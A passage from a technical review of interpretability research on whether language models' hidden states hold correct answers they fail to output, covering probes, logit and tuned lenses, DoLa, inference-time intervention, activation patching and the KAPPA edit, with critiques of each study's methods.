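| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

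On disagreements about facts, the model's own states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine comparisons. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and began to grow at around layers 10 to 15. The researchers interpret this as a trace of each model's own attempt to retrieve the fact. In mathematics, there was no advantage at any depth, perhaps because the structure of a problem makes it hard for every model. *No answer needed* reports a similar difference. A probe trained on trivia questions predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than features of the question did, but it did poorly on mathematical word problems.

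The effect is small. The published differences imply that a model's own states predicted its success on the factual disagreements with an average AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions. The differences in the table may also overstate the advantage of the model's own states, because a probe that detects whether the other model knows the answer will be wrong on every disagreement, which lowers the external score.

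*Masked by Consensus* supports the claim that hidden states contain some information about a model's own factual recall that other models lack. It does not test whether hidden states contain the right answer when recall fails.

### A conclusion that reversed with the scoring rule

The result of comparing a probe with a model's outputs can depend on the choice of output score. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. With Qwen2.5 7B, selecting answers by this score gave 80% accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 48% when selecting by the model's output probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the internal representation contains more information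 about correctness than the output uses.

A later version of the same paper has the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The difference lies mainly in how the model gets to answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways of scoring a multiple-choice question:

- **Cloze scoring** appends each option to the question separately and compares their log-probabilities. The model never sees the other options.
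- **Lettered scoring** lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and takes the letter with the highest probability.

The first version compared the direction only with cloze scoring. The later version, which tested 12 models, added lettered scoring. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons but lost to lettered scoring in all 36. Armstrong and colleagues had therefore found a weakness in cloze scoring, which they initially mistook for a gap between the model's knowledge and its output.

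The comparison with lettered scoring is also imperfect, because lettered scoring lets the model compare the options with each other, while the direction scores each option alone. But a fair test of the claim that a model fails to express what it knows should use the format in which the model expresses the most knowledge.

The later abstract makes an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the first version, a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples beat cloze scoring by 38 to 52 percentage points, while one computed from science questions beat it by only 5 to 13 points on the smaller models. Some of the larger gain may come from style, since true answers to such questions tend to be cautious and false ones confident. A classifier given only the text of the answers would test this directly.

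The first version also included a test on open questions, in which the researchers generated five answers per question and used the science direction to choose among them. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. They attribute the failure to the longer, more varied form of the generated answers.

### Truth, prominence and belief

Even if a probe passed all these controls, that would not settle whether the model believes what the probe reads. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that existing probes do not measure belief, even if language models have beliefs. In their summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they report that the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B, and argue that the methods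 also face conceptual problems.

Training a probe for belief on truth labels is difficult because a belief can be false. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probe should classify "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true. But the training label for that sentence is "false", so training would push the probe away from what the model believes. Researchers can avoid this by using facts that the model surely knows, but then truth also coincides with other properties, such as being widely repeated, and the probe may learn one of those instead.

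Methods without labels avoid the conflict but have too little information to separate truth from other features, which is how CCS probes came to detect the word "Banana" instead. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the result depends on the wording of the prompt, with no principled reason to prefer one wording. This is a serious problem for a method meant for questions nobody knows the answer to, because nobody could tell which wording had worked.

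*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial reply. It identifies prominent features in the hidden states and removes them before training the probe, which made the probes less likely to pick up distracting features. In its experiments, distracting features also had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. But removing such features helps a probe find knowledge only if knowledge is the most prominent feature left, which is again hard to check without labels.

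*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* argues that CCS finds a feature shared by several datasets rather than a different quirk in each, although nobody knows whether this feature corresponds to the model's beliefs. The post also notes that random probes score above 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline. One reason is that researchers choose the better of the two ways to assign "yes" and "no", so a random probe that is right 45% of the time is scored as 55% accurate.

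Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs, and they consider the arguments against it misguided. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reject three related arguments that language models cannot represent the world, including that they are "merely stochastic parrots" trained to predict the next word. But these replies support only the possibility that models have beliefs, which is not enough to show that a probe's accuracy measures belief.

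How much this matters depends on the claim. *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge only by how answers are ranked, so a probe can find it whether or not the model believes anything. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so calling the probe a lie detector also requires evidence about what the model believes.

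## Tracing the answer through the layers

The logit lens applies the model's own output map to earlier layers, so it is less likely than a probe to pick up information that the model never uses. If "Canberra" ranks first at layer 20, the hidden state already points in a direction that the final layer would turn into "Canberra". Applying the lens to every layer can show whether a right answer ranks first midway through the network and then drops in rank.

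### Canberra leads, then loses

Suppose the logit lens gives these scores for the capital of Australia:

| Layer | Canberra | Sydney | Margin for Canberra | Canberra's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 73% |
| Final | 11 | 12 | −1 | 27% |

Canberra's probability drops sharply even though its logit rises by 5, because Sydney's logit rises by 7. In another network, Sydney might stay at 12 while Canberra falls from 13 to 11. The margins and shares would be the same, but later layers lower the right answer's logit only in the second network. Researchers often call both cases "suppression", so it matters whether a study measures the right answer's logit or only how it compares with a rival's.

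### How the logit lens misreads a layer

The logit lens applies the output map to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one, which is equivalent to setting all the remaining updates to zero. It therefore omits anything the later layers usually add, such as a constant bias towards common words. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions, in which case the output map decodes the earlier layers incorrectly.

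*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured these errors in the logit lens. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

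The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translation step, trained separately for each layer:

tuned lens reading = output map applied to (*A* × hidden state + *b*)

The matrix *A* converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector *b* represents the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts both until the reading matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible on ordinary text. Training uses no true-or-false labels, so the lens has little opportunity to learn facts the model lacks. The features that most affected the tuned lens also tended to most affect the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M.

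However, the training target rewards the lens for predicting the model's final answer, even when an earlier layer favours a different one. If a model reliably turns "Canberra" into "Sydney" between layer 20 and the end, a well-trained lens could learn to read "Sydney" at layer 20, which would hide the change.

### Vegetables labelled as sports

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that right answers can be ahead of wrong ones midway through a model's layers. Its prompts contained up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model then has to label "beet". The main experiments covered 11 models and 14 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment or topic, with 1,000 prompts per model and dataset. The researchers compared each label's probability with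 its median over the dataset to remove any general bias towards one label.

With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 65.5% accurate when the examples' labels were right and 37.4% accurate when they were wrong. In the early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy for both kinds of prompt. The accuracies then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

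The researchers next removed parts of the later layers. The table shows accuracy after false examples, in percent:

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The rise of 10.3 points in GPT-J means that in at least a tenth of cases, the right label ranked first at layer 16 but not at the final layer. Removing late attention alone had nearly the same effect, while removing late MLPs did very little. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the differences for GPT-NeoX could be noise. But the other models changed in the same direction, and in Llama 2 7B, stopping at layer 19 outperformed the full model on all 14 datasets.

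Attention is a plausible cause because it is the part of a layer that can copy from earlier text. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different tokens. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples, such as the label after "tomato" when the model has to label "beet". They used only the toy task to choose the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly, then set those heads' outputs to zero. This reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were right. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's.

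This is good causal evidence that a few late heads copy false labels, but weaker evidence that the model had the right answer and lost it. After false examples, GPT-J's accuracy at layer 16 was only 47.7%, compared with 64.0% at the same layer after correct examples, so the false examples had already caused much of the drop in accuracy. What counts as right is also debatable, since someone who has seen 40 vegetables labelled "sport" might reasonably conclude that "sport" is the expected answer.

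*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the experiment on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, which the logit lens could not decode. When the models were given false examples, accuracy on one dataset again peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. User pressure and contradicting text can also mislead a model, and a later section covers both.

### Olympia and Seattle

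The layers can also suggest a way to choose better answers. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the idea that later layers add factual knowledge. In their example, "Seattle" is likely at every layer as the capital of Washington state, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the higher layers. DoLa therefore rewards tokens that gain:

score of a token = log (final probability / probability at an earlier layer)

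For each new token, DoLa compares the final layer's predictions with those of whichever candidate layer differs from it most. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, which excludes unlikely words whose probability happened to rise. Suppose "Seattle" rises from 45% in the earlier layer to 50% in the final one, while "Olympia" rises from 5% to 30%. Greedy decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia" because its probability grew sixfold.

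DoLa assumes nearly the opposite of what Halawi and colleagues found. They got better answers by stopping at a middle layer, whereas DoLa moves the output further from that of an earlier layer. DoLa would worsen the answer in the Canberra example, where Canberra's share falls from 73% to 27% while Sydney's grows. The two findings can hold for different tasks, but they can't both be general rules about which layers hold the correct answer.

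Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of the first LLaMA model on TruthfulQA and reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of written answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8%.

Later tests mostly failed to find such gains in other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. They also found a scoring error in the original multiple-choice tests, which had added up DoLa's scores without converting them to probabilities, so an answer's length could affect its total. On LLaMA 7B, DoLa had appeared to raise the share of probability on true answers from 41% to 64%. With correct scoring, the share still rose substantially, to 52%. Pythia 6.9B also improved, but the other eight models gained almost nothing or got worse. In Qwen 2 72B, the share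 fell from 63% to 46%.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest a reason. They tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA through the layers and found that both stayed low, then rose at the same layer. So comparing the final layer with an early one does little to identify the true answer.

The gains extend beyond LLaMA and Pythia. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raised Gemma 7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.5% to 36.8%, but that methods of this kind lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on another factuality test.

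Models trained to follow instructions may benefit less from DoLa. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested seven DoLa settings on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The best scored 60.0% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, two questions fewer than greedy decoding, which scored 61.0%. Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the original code does not support this model, so a flaw in the new version could have hidden a small benefit. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised its score by 12 points.

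### Counting the p's in "apple"

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues make a more direct claim of late suppression. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

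Linear probes could decode the count at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, on words outside their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost before that point.

High probe accuracy does not prove that the model counted the letters. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, and a linear probe adds up features. If the hidden state records which letters each part of the word contains, the probe might do the counting itself.

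The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens, which Datta and colleagues applied to about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. At each step, they subtracted the right count's probability from that of the model's eventual answer. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to this gap on average:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
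| Attention in the last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The last MLP was the only component with a sizeable effect in both models. The effects varied greatly between prompts, but the range within one standard deviation of the average was mostly above zero. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern.

Datta and colleagues conclude that these components lower the right answer. But the gap between the right and wrong answers also widens when both rise but the wrong one rises faster, as in the Canberra table. They report that the last layer raised the probability of the model's preferred answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. If these figures are percentage points and can be compared with the table, the right count's probability rose by about 13 points in Qwen's last layer and hardly changed in Llama's.

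Qwen answers "1" almost regardless of the word, and the same push towards "1" would favour the right answer whenever the true count is 1. That looks more like the bias towards YES in the logic task than a mechanism that detects the right answer and removes it. Comparing the same components on prompts that the model answered correctly would help distinguish the two explanations.

Activation patching gives the claim some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, most states copied from a prompt with a different count either moved the output towards that prompt's answer or had little effect. One late attention head consistently moved the output away from that answer, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

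### Late layers that correct errors

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (July 2026) found the reverse pattern. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one detail, such as whether they contain a negation, so that the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. Subtracting the logit margin in one context from the margin in the other cancels any general preference for a particular word. The 17 models tested, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, but many leaned towards the wrong answer in their middle layers before the late layers corrected it.

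Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt to check that this was not an artifact of the logit lens. The copied states made the model produce the wrong answer. The check was necessary because the average lean towards the wrong answer in Llama 3 8B was 0.72 when measured with the logit lens, but only 0.023 in the copying test.

The tuned lens also had the weakness described earlier. When Deng trained one on the same kind of prompts used in the test, much of the lean disappeared from its readings, apparently because the lens had learned the later correction. The lean reappeared with a tuned lens trained on general text.

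Deng then weakened or removed the updates from the last 15% of layers. If those layers correct wrong answers, removing their updates should mainly harm the items where the middle layers had most strongly favored the wrong answer. This happened in a second set of prompts, about who did what to whom. In Qwen2.5-7B, 29.3% of answers changed in the third of items where the middle layers most favored the wrong answer, compared with 3.4% in the third where they favored it least. On the original pairs, the figures were 11.0% and 0%, and overall accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, so most right answers did not depend on this correction.

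How much a model relies on late correction seems to depend on its training. In Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, the assistant-trained versions leaned further towards the wrong answer midway through the layers than the versions without that training. In Llama 3 8B, the assistant-trained version leaned slightly less than the version without it.

### Mary, John and the repeated name

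Lowering an answer's logit can also help a model answer correctly. Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin studied how three Pythia models learn this task. In the fully trained models, they identified an attention head that attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that name. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced the margin for "Mary" by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, 1.76 in the 410-million one and 1.59 in the 1-billion one. Accuracy stayed at 78%, 90% and 99%, so other components also support the right name.

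Early in training, the models chose the wrong name more often than the right one. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name into the output, but the suppressing head was barely active and put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, that head put 85% of its attention there, and accuracy had begun to recover.

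As a causal test, the researchers gave the early models the final weights of this one head and changed nothing else. This recovered 35%, 68% and 41% of the margin's improvement over full training in the smallest, middle and largest models, respectively. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 68.7%.

The study adds a case in which suppression supports the right answer. A head that lowers a token's logit is harmful only if that token is the right answer. The "before" in the title refers to training time, so the study does not show a wrong answer leading in early layers and losing in later ones.

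### A lion heard as a wolf

Both kinds of late change depend on the right and wrong answers competing until near the end. Some wrong answers may form much earlier. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) examined Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes sound as well as text. The model received clips either as sound or as captions it had written itself. For one clip of a roar, it answered "lion" from the sound and "wolf" from the caption.

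Fan and colleagues found 73 clips that the model got right from the sound but wrong from the caption. Using the logit lens, they found that the wrong concept took over at a median of 12% of the way through the 48 layers. In their other experiments, the sound began to make right answers readable at about the same depth. In 84.9% of cases, the wrong answer had formed before the output layer.

A depth of 12% is around layer 6, where the researchers acknowledge the logit lens is least reliable. The captions also omitted the sound that identified the animal, so these runs may never have contained the right answer. The result is therefore about where wrong answers form when information is missing, and provides little evidence about right answers that get lost.

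A smaller analysis in the same paper comes closer to factual recall. It covers 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly from text but wrongly from speech. The right answer was readable in the middle layers in 83% of the text runs and 62% of the speech runs. In some speech runs, it ranked first before the model garbled it in its spoken output. But other answers may have been readable in the same layers, so readability alone does not show that the right answer ranked first.

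### Why both patterns can appear in one network

Part of the disagreement comes from which runs each study examined. Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens only to runs that ended in wrong answers, so any right answer that ranked first in the middle layers had to be overtaken later. Deng used tasks that the models nearly always get right, so nearly every wrong answer that ranked first midway had to be replaced by the right one. If the top-ranked answer often changes between layers, the first design will find late errors and the second will find late corrections, even in the same network.

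This does not explain everything, because experiments that removed components found that late layers can make answers either worse or better. Late attention heads in GPT-J copy false labels, while late layers in Qwen2.5-7B correct errors about who did what to whom. Late layers do suppress right answers, but only in particular tasks, so a middle layer's top answer is not generally more reliable than the final one.

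The evidence is thinner for stored facts such as capitals. Most of these tasks supply the necessary information in the prompt, and in the TruthfulQA trajectories from Da Silva and colleagues, right and wrong answers rise together instead of the right answer leading early. A trajectory also cannot show whether a different final layer would have produced the right answer. Researchers have tested this by editing that layer directly.

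## Changing internal states to bring out the right answer

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, and the probe's results also depend on how researchers train it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same layers of Qwen3 8B. They compared pairs of failed reasoning attempts, where one step had made one attempt unrecoverable but the model could still have reached the right answer from the other. One probe gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher score in 76% of pairs, and the other did so in only 40%, so the same hidden states supported opposite rankings.

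Editing a hidden state is a stronger test, because the model itself has to respond, but the right answer may come from the edit. Adding enough to the logit of "Canberra" will make any model answer "Canberra", even one that has never learned anything about Australia. An edit therefore proves less when the researchers put more of the answer into it. An edit may also work through a route the model does not normally use. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, cites earlier work in which edits acted through "dormant pathways", separate from where the information seemed to be. So a successful edit shows that a change is enough to produce the right answer, but not that its absence caused the original error.

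### Shifting attention heads towards truth

The best-known early attempt is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They developed it on LLaMA 7B with the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. It works as follows:

1. Run the questions through the model with true and false answers, and train a linear probe on the output of each attention head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best had an accuracy of 83.3%.
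2. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main experiments. For each, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
3. While the model writes an answer, shift each chosen head's output in that direction at every token.

The shift follows this formula:

edited output = original output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the unit-length direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. Li and colleagues used an α of 15 to 20, which moves the output well outside its usual range. The shift is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular question.

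"I have no comment" counts as a true answer on TruthfulQA, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions, ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In Vicuna, another such version, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, while the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. These figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving fewer informative answers.

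Putting worked examples in the prompt improved the original LLaMA 7B more than ITI did. When each method could use 5% of the questions, ITI raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, worked examples raised it to 49.5%, and the two together raised it to 51.4%.

The best direction for reading truth was not the best one for changing the output. Li and colleagues also tried the direction given by each probe's weights, which the probe uses to separate true from false. It raised the score only to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference between averages and 31.2% for random directions.

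It is also unclear how much of the effect concerns facts, because many true answers on TruthfulQA are cautious in style and ITI may partly be making the model more cautious. When Alpaca had to rank fixed answers instead of writing its own, ITI raised its accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The researchers also applied the TruthfulQA directions to ordinary factual questions, where LLaMA 7B had to rank the right answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on search-engine questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia.

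Later work suggests caution about similar methods. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) tested a close relative of ITI that adds a difference between averages to the whole hidden state. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 62.3%, but improved results on three reasoning benchmarks by at most 0.6 points. Nadaf also cites a finding that such shifts can help on average while moving many individual examples in the wrong direction.

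### How Sydney gets its lead

ITI acts on heads throughout the network, and many layers then process the result. An edit to the final hidden state is easier to interpret because only the output map comes after it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) made this kind of edit in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its main title with the paper by Sok and colleagues described earlier.

The output map contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit depends on how far the final hidden state extends in the direction of that vector, which Ruscio and Thompson call the token's support:

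logit = support × length of the token's vector

The length is fixed, so for any given token only the support changes from one question to the next.

Ruscio and Thompson split the right token's margin over its strongest rival into two parts. They average the final hidden states over all test questions and apply the output map to the average, which gives every token a baseline logit. Whatever remains of a token's logit is specific to the question:

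margin = difference in baseline logits + difference in question-specific parts

The Canberra example could split like this:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra minus Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Question-specific part | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Logit | 11 | 12 | −1 |

In this invented case, the question favours Canberra, but not by enough to overcome Sydney's head start.

In real errors, the wrong token often has a similar head start. In eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the rival had a higher baseline logit than the right answer in 67% to 82% of failures. Baseline logits also correlated with the logarithm of a token's frequency in ordinary text (0.50 to 0.57), so common words tend to start ahead. Part of the 67% to 82% is built into the comparison, because the rival is by definition the highest-scoring wrong token, and a token with a high baseline is more likely to score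 highest.

Frequency alone rarely decides the answer. Ruscio and Thompson removed the component of the final hidden state along a direction associated with frequency. This usually helped the right token a little, but it made the model select that token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

### Raising the right token

The main experiment used 500 questions per model from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works. The prompts included three worked examples. A model failed a question if it did not rank the first token of the right answer above every other token containing a letter or digit. Each model failed between 358 and 426 questions.

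Ruscio and Thompson first checked how often the right token was decodable in these failures. To pass their test, its peak score in the middle layers had to beat those of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. With the logit lens, the right token passed in 23% to 42% of failures. A random ranking against eight alternatives would pass about 11% of the time, and a probe trained on random labels passed 10% to 15% of the time. The signal is therefore real, but the test is lenient, since a token can beat eight alternatives while ranking far down the full vocabulary. Only 10% to 16% of failures had a right token that three different readers could all decode.

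They then edited the final hidden state so that the right token's support matched the median in the model's own successful answers. Suppose the vector for "Canberra" has length 2 and its support is 5.5, so its logit is 2 × 5.5 = 11. If the median support is 7, the edit raises the logit to 14. The vectors for Canberra and Sydney partly overlap, so the edit may also raise Sydney's logit, say from 12 to 12.9, but Canberra's is now higher. If Sydney's logit had started at 13.5, it would have risen to 14.4 and stayed higher than Canberra's.

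In a second experiment, they set the support of the rival to the level that rivals usually have in successful answers. The table gives the results as percentages of failures:

| Model | Right token decodable by logit lens | Selected after raising it | Selected after adjusting the rival | Full answer correct after raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 84.9 | 7.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 83.0 | 4.3 | 30.5 |
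| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 83.0 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 37.3 | 92.2 | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 | 90.7 | 2.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 25.6 | 90.6 | 2.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8 | 89.3 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 87.0 | 7.6 | 33.9 |

Random changes of the same size selected the right token in at most 0.6% of failures, so the direction of the edit is essential. But that direction comes from the known answer. The formula doesn't depend on the chosen token being right, so raising "Melbourne" to the same level would probably select "Melbourne" about as easily. Applying the edit to wrong answers of the same kind would have been a more informative control than making random changes.

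The two edits aren't equivalent, so the contrast between 83–92% and 3–8% doesn't by itself show that models fail because the right token is too weak rather than because the rival is too strong. The first edit moves the right token to a level at which right tokens usually win. The second may barely lower the rival, or may even raise it if its support was already below the usual level. Even when the second edit lowers the rival, such as Sydney, another wrong token, such as Melbourne, can still win. In five Qwen3 models, where the second edit could only lower the rival, it still made the right token win in just 1.2% to 5.9% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson treat the results as evidence about what is enough to change the selection, not about what caused the errors.

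The first edit's success rate also varies by model. In the Qwen3 family, the edit selected the right token in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

The edit worked less well on failures where the right token was decodable, although it should have worked best on these if it was releasing an answer that the model had nearly given. Depending on the reader, it selected the right token in 74% to 90% of decodable failures, compared with 83% to 92% of all failures. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that was decodable by the logit lens with a non-decodable one that had a similar starting margin. In all eight models, the edit succeeded less often on the decodable failures, by 7 to 16 percentage points. These comparisons are provisional because the code matched records by the text of the question, which can mix up repeated questions. The Qwen3 experiments avoided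 this problem and found the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 31 points. One possible reason is that the decodable tokens started closer to the target level, so the edit moved them less.

Selecting the right first token usually did not produce a right answer. The full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of failures. Even this partly reflects help from the researchers, because the edit supplies the whole answer when it is a single token and a strong hint when it is longer.

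All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A model rescales its final hidden state once before applying the output map, but the earlier code rescaled it twice. In Qwen2.5 3B, the doubly rescaled state gave the model's actual top token in only 16% of the cases checked. The earlier version reported that raising the right token almost never worked in that model, but the corrected figure is 91%. The prompts and the selection of failures also changed between versions, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

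### Borrowing a state from a successful prompt

In the next experiment, Ruscio and Thompson took the missing information from the model instead of from the output map. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" instead of "Q:" and "A:", with the wording of the question unchanged. After searching up to 500 questions, they found only 18 to 45 such cases per model, so changing the format rarely affected whether the answer was correct.

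They then used activation patching. About three-quarters of the way through the layers, they replaced the last position's hidden state in the failing run with the one from the successful run, and let the remaining layers run. The model then selected the right token in 56% to 89% of cases. With a state from a successful run on a different question, it did so in 0% to 12%, so the effect depends on the particular fact and not on a general feature of successful runs.

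As with any change of prompt, these cases are better evidence about what the weights hold than about the failing run. The successful run may already have computed the answer by three-quarters of the way through its layers, and the patch would then copy that answer into the failing run. Still, the result suggests that late suppression is not the main problem in most of these cases, since the remaining layers could express the right answer once it reached them.

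Ruscio and Thompson also tried copying only parts of the computation. When they copied MLP outputs from the last quarter of the layers, the model selected the right token in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a different question. Copying late attention outputs alone had a clear effect in only two of the eight models. Copying attention and MLP outputs from the middle layers also worked in 39% to 74% of cases, so the experiment does not show that the failing run goes wrong in one particular place.

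In a further test, the researchers took failures where the logit lens could decode the right token and removed that token's direction from a middle-layer hidden state. The token's final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. This suggests that the information the lens decodes does influence the output, but too weakly to make the right token the top prediction. However, layers only add to the hidden state, so removing a token's own direction would lower its final logit almost automatically. Removing the direction of another plausible answer would have been a fairer control. These results are provisional for the same reason as the paired comparisons, although the Qwen3 models gave similar ones.

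### Making the output follow a probe

Park and colleagues used an edit that needs an answer key to build but not to apply. They trained two linear probes on multiple-choice questions. A "knowledge" probe predicts the right option, and a "prediction" probe predicts the option the model will choose. Both probes score every option from the same hidden state.

Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the second set of scores into line with the first:

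prediction scores of the edited state = knowledge scores of the original state

Suppose the prediction probe gives Sydney 3 and Canberra 1, while the knowledge probe gives Sydney 1 and Canberra 2. KAPPA changes the state until the prediction probe also gives Sydney 1 and Canberra 2, and the later layers then turn the changed state into an answer. The researchers can apply the edit at several layers. With six edited layers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed as follows:

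| Questions | Original model (%) | With KAPPA (%) | Knowledge probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Logic and algorithms | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |

The gain on TruthfulQA was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, from 58.8% to 64.1%, even though the probe reached 80.1%.

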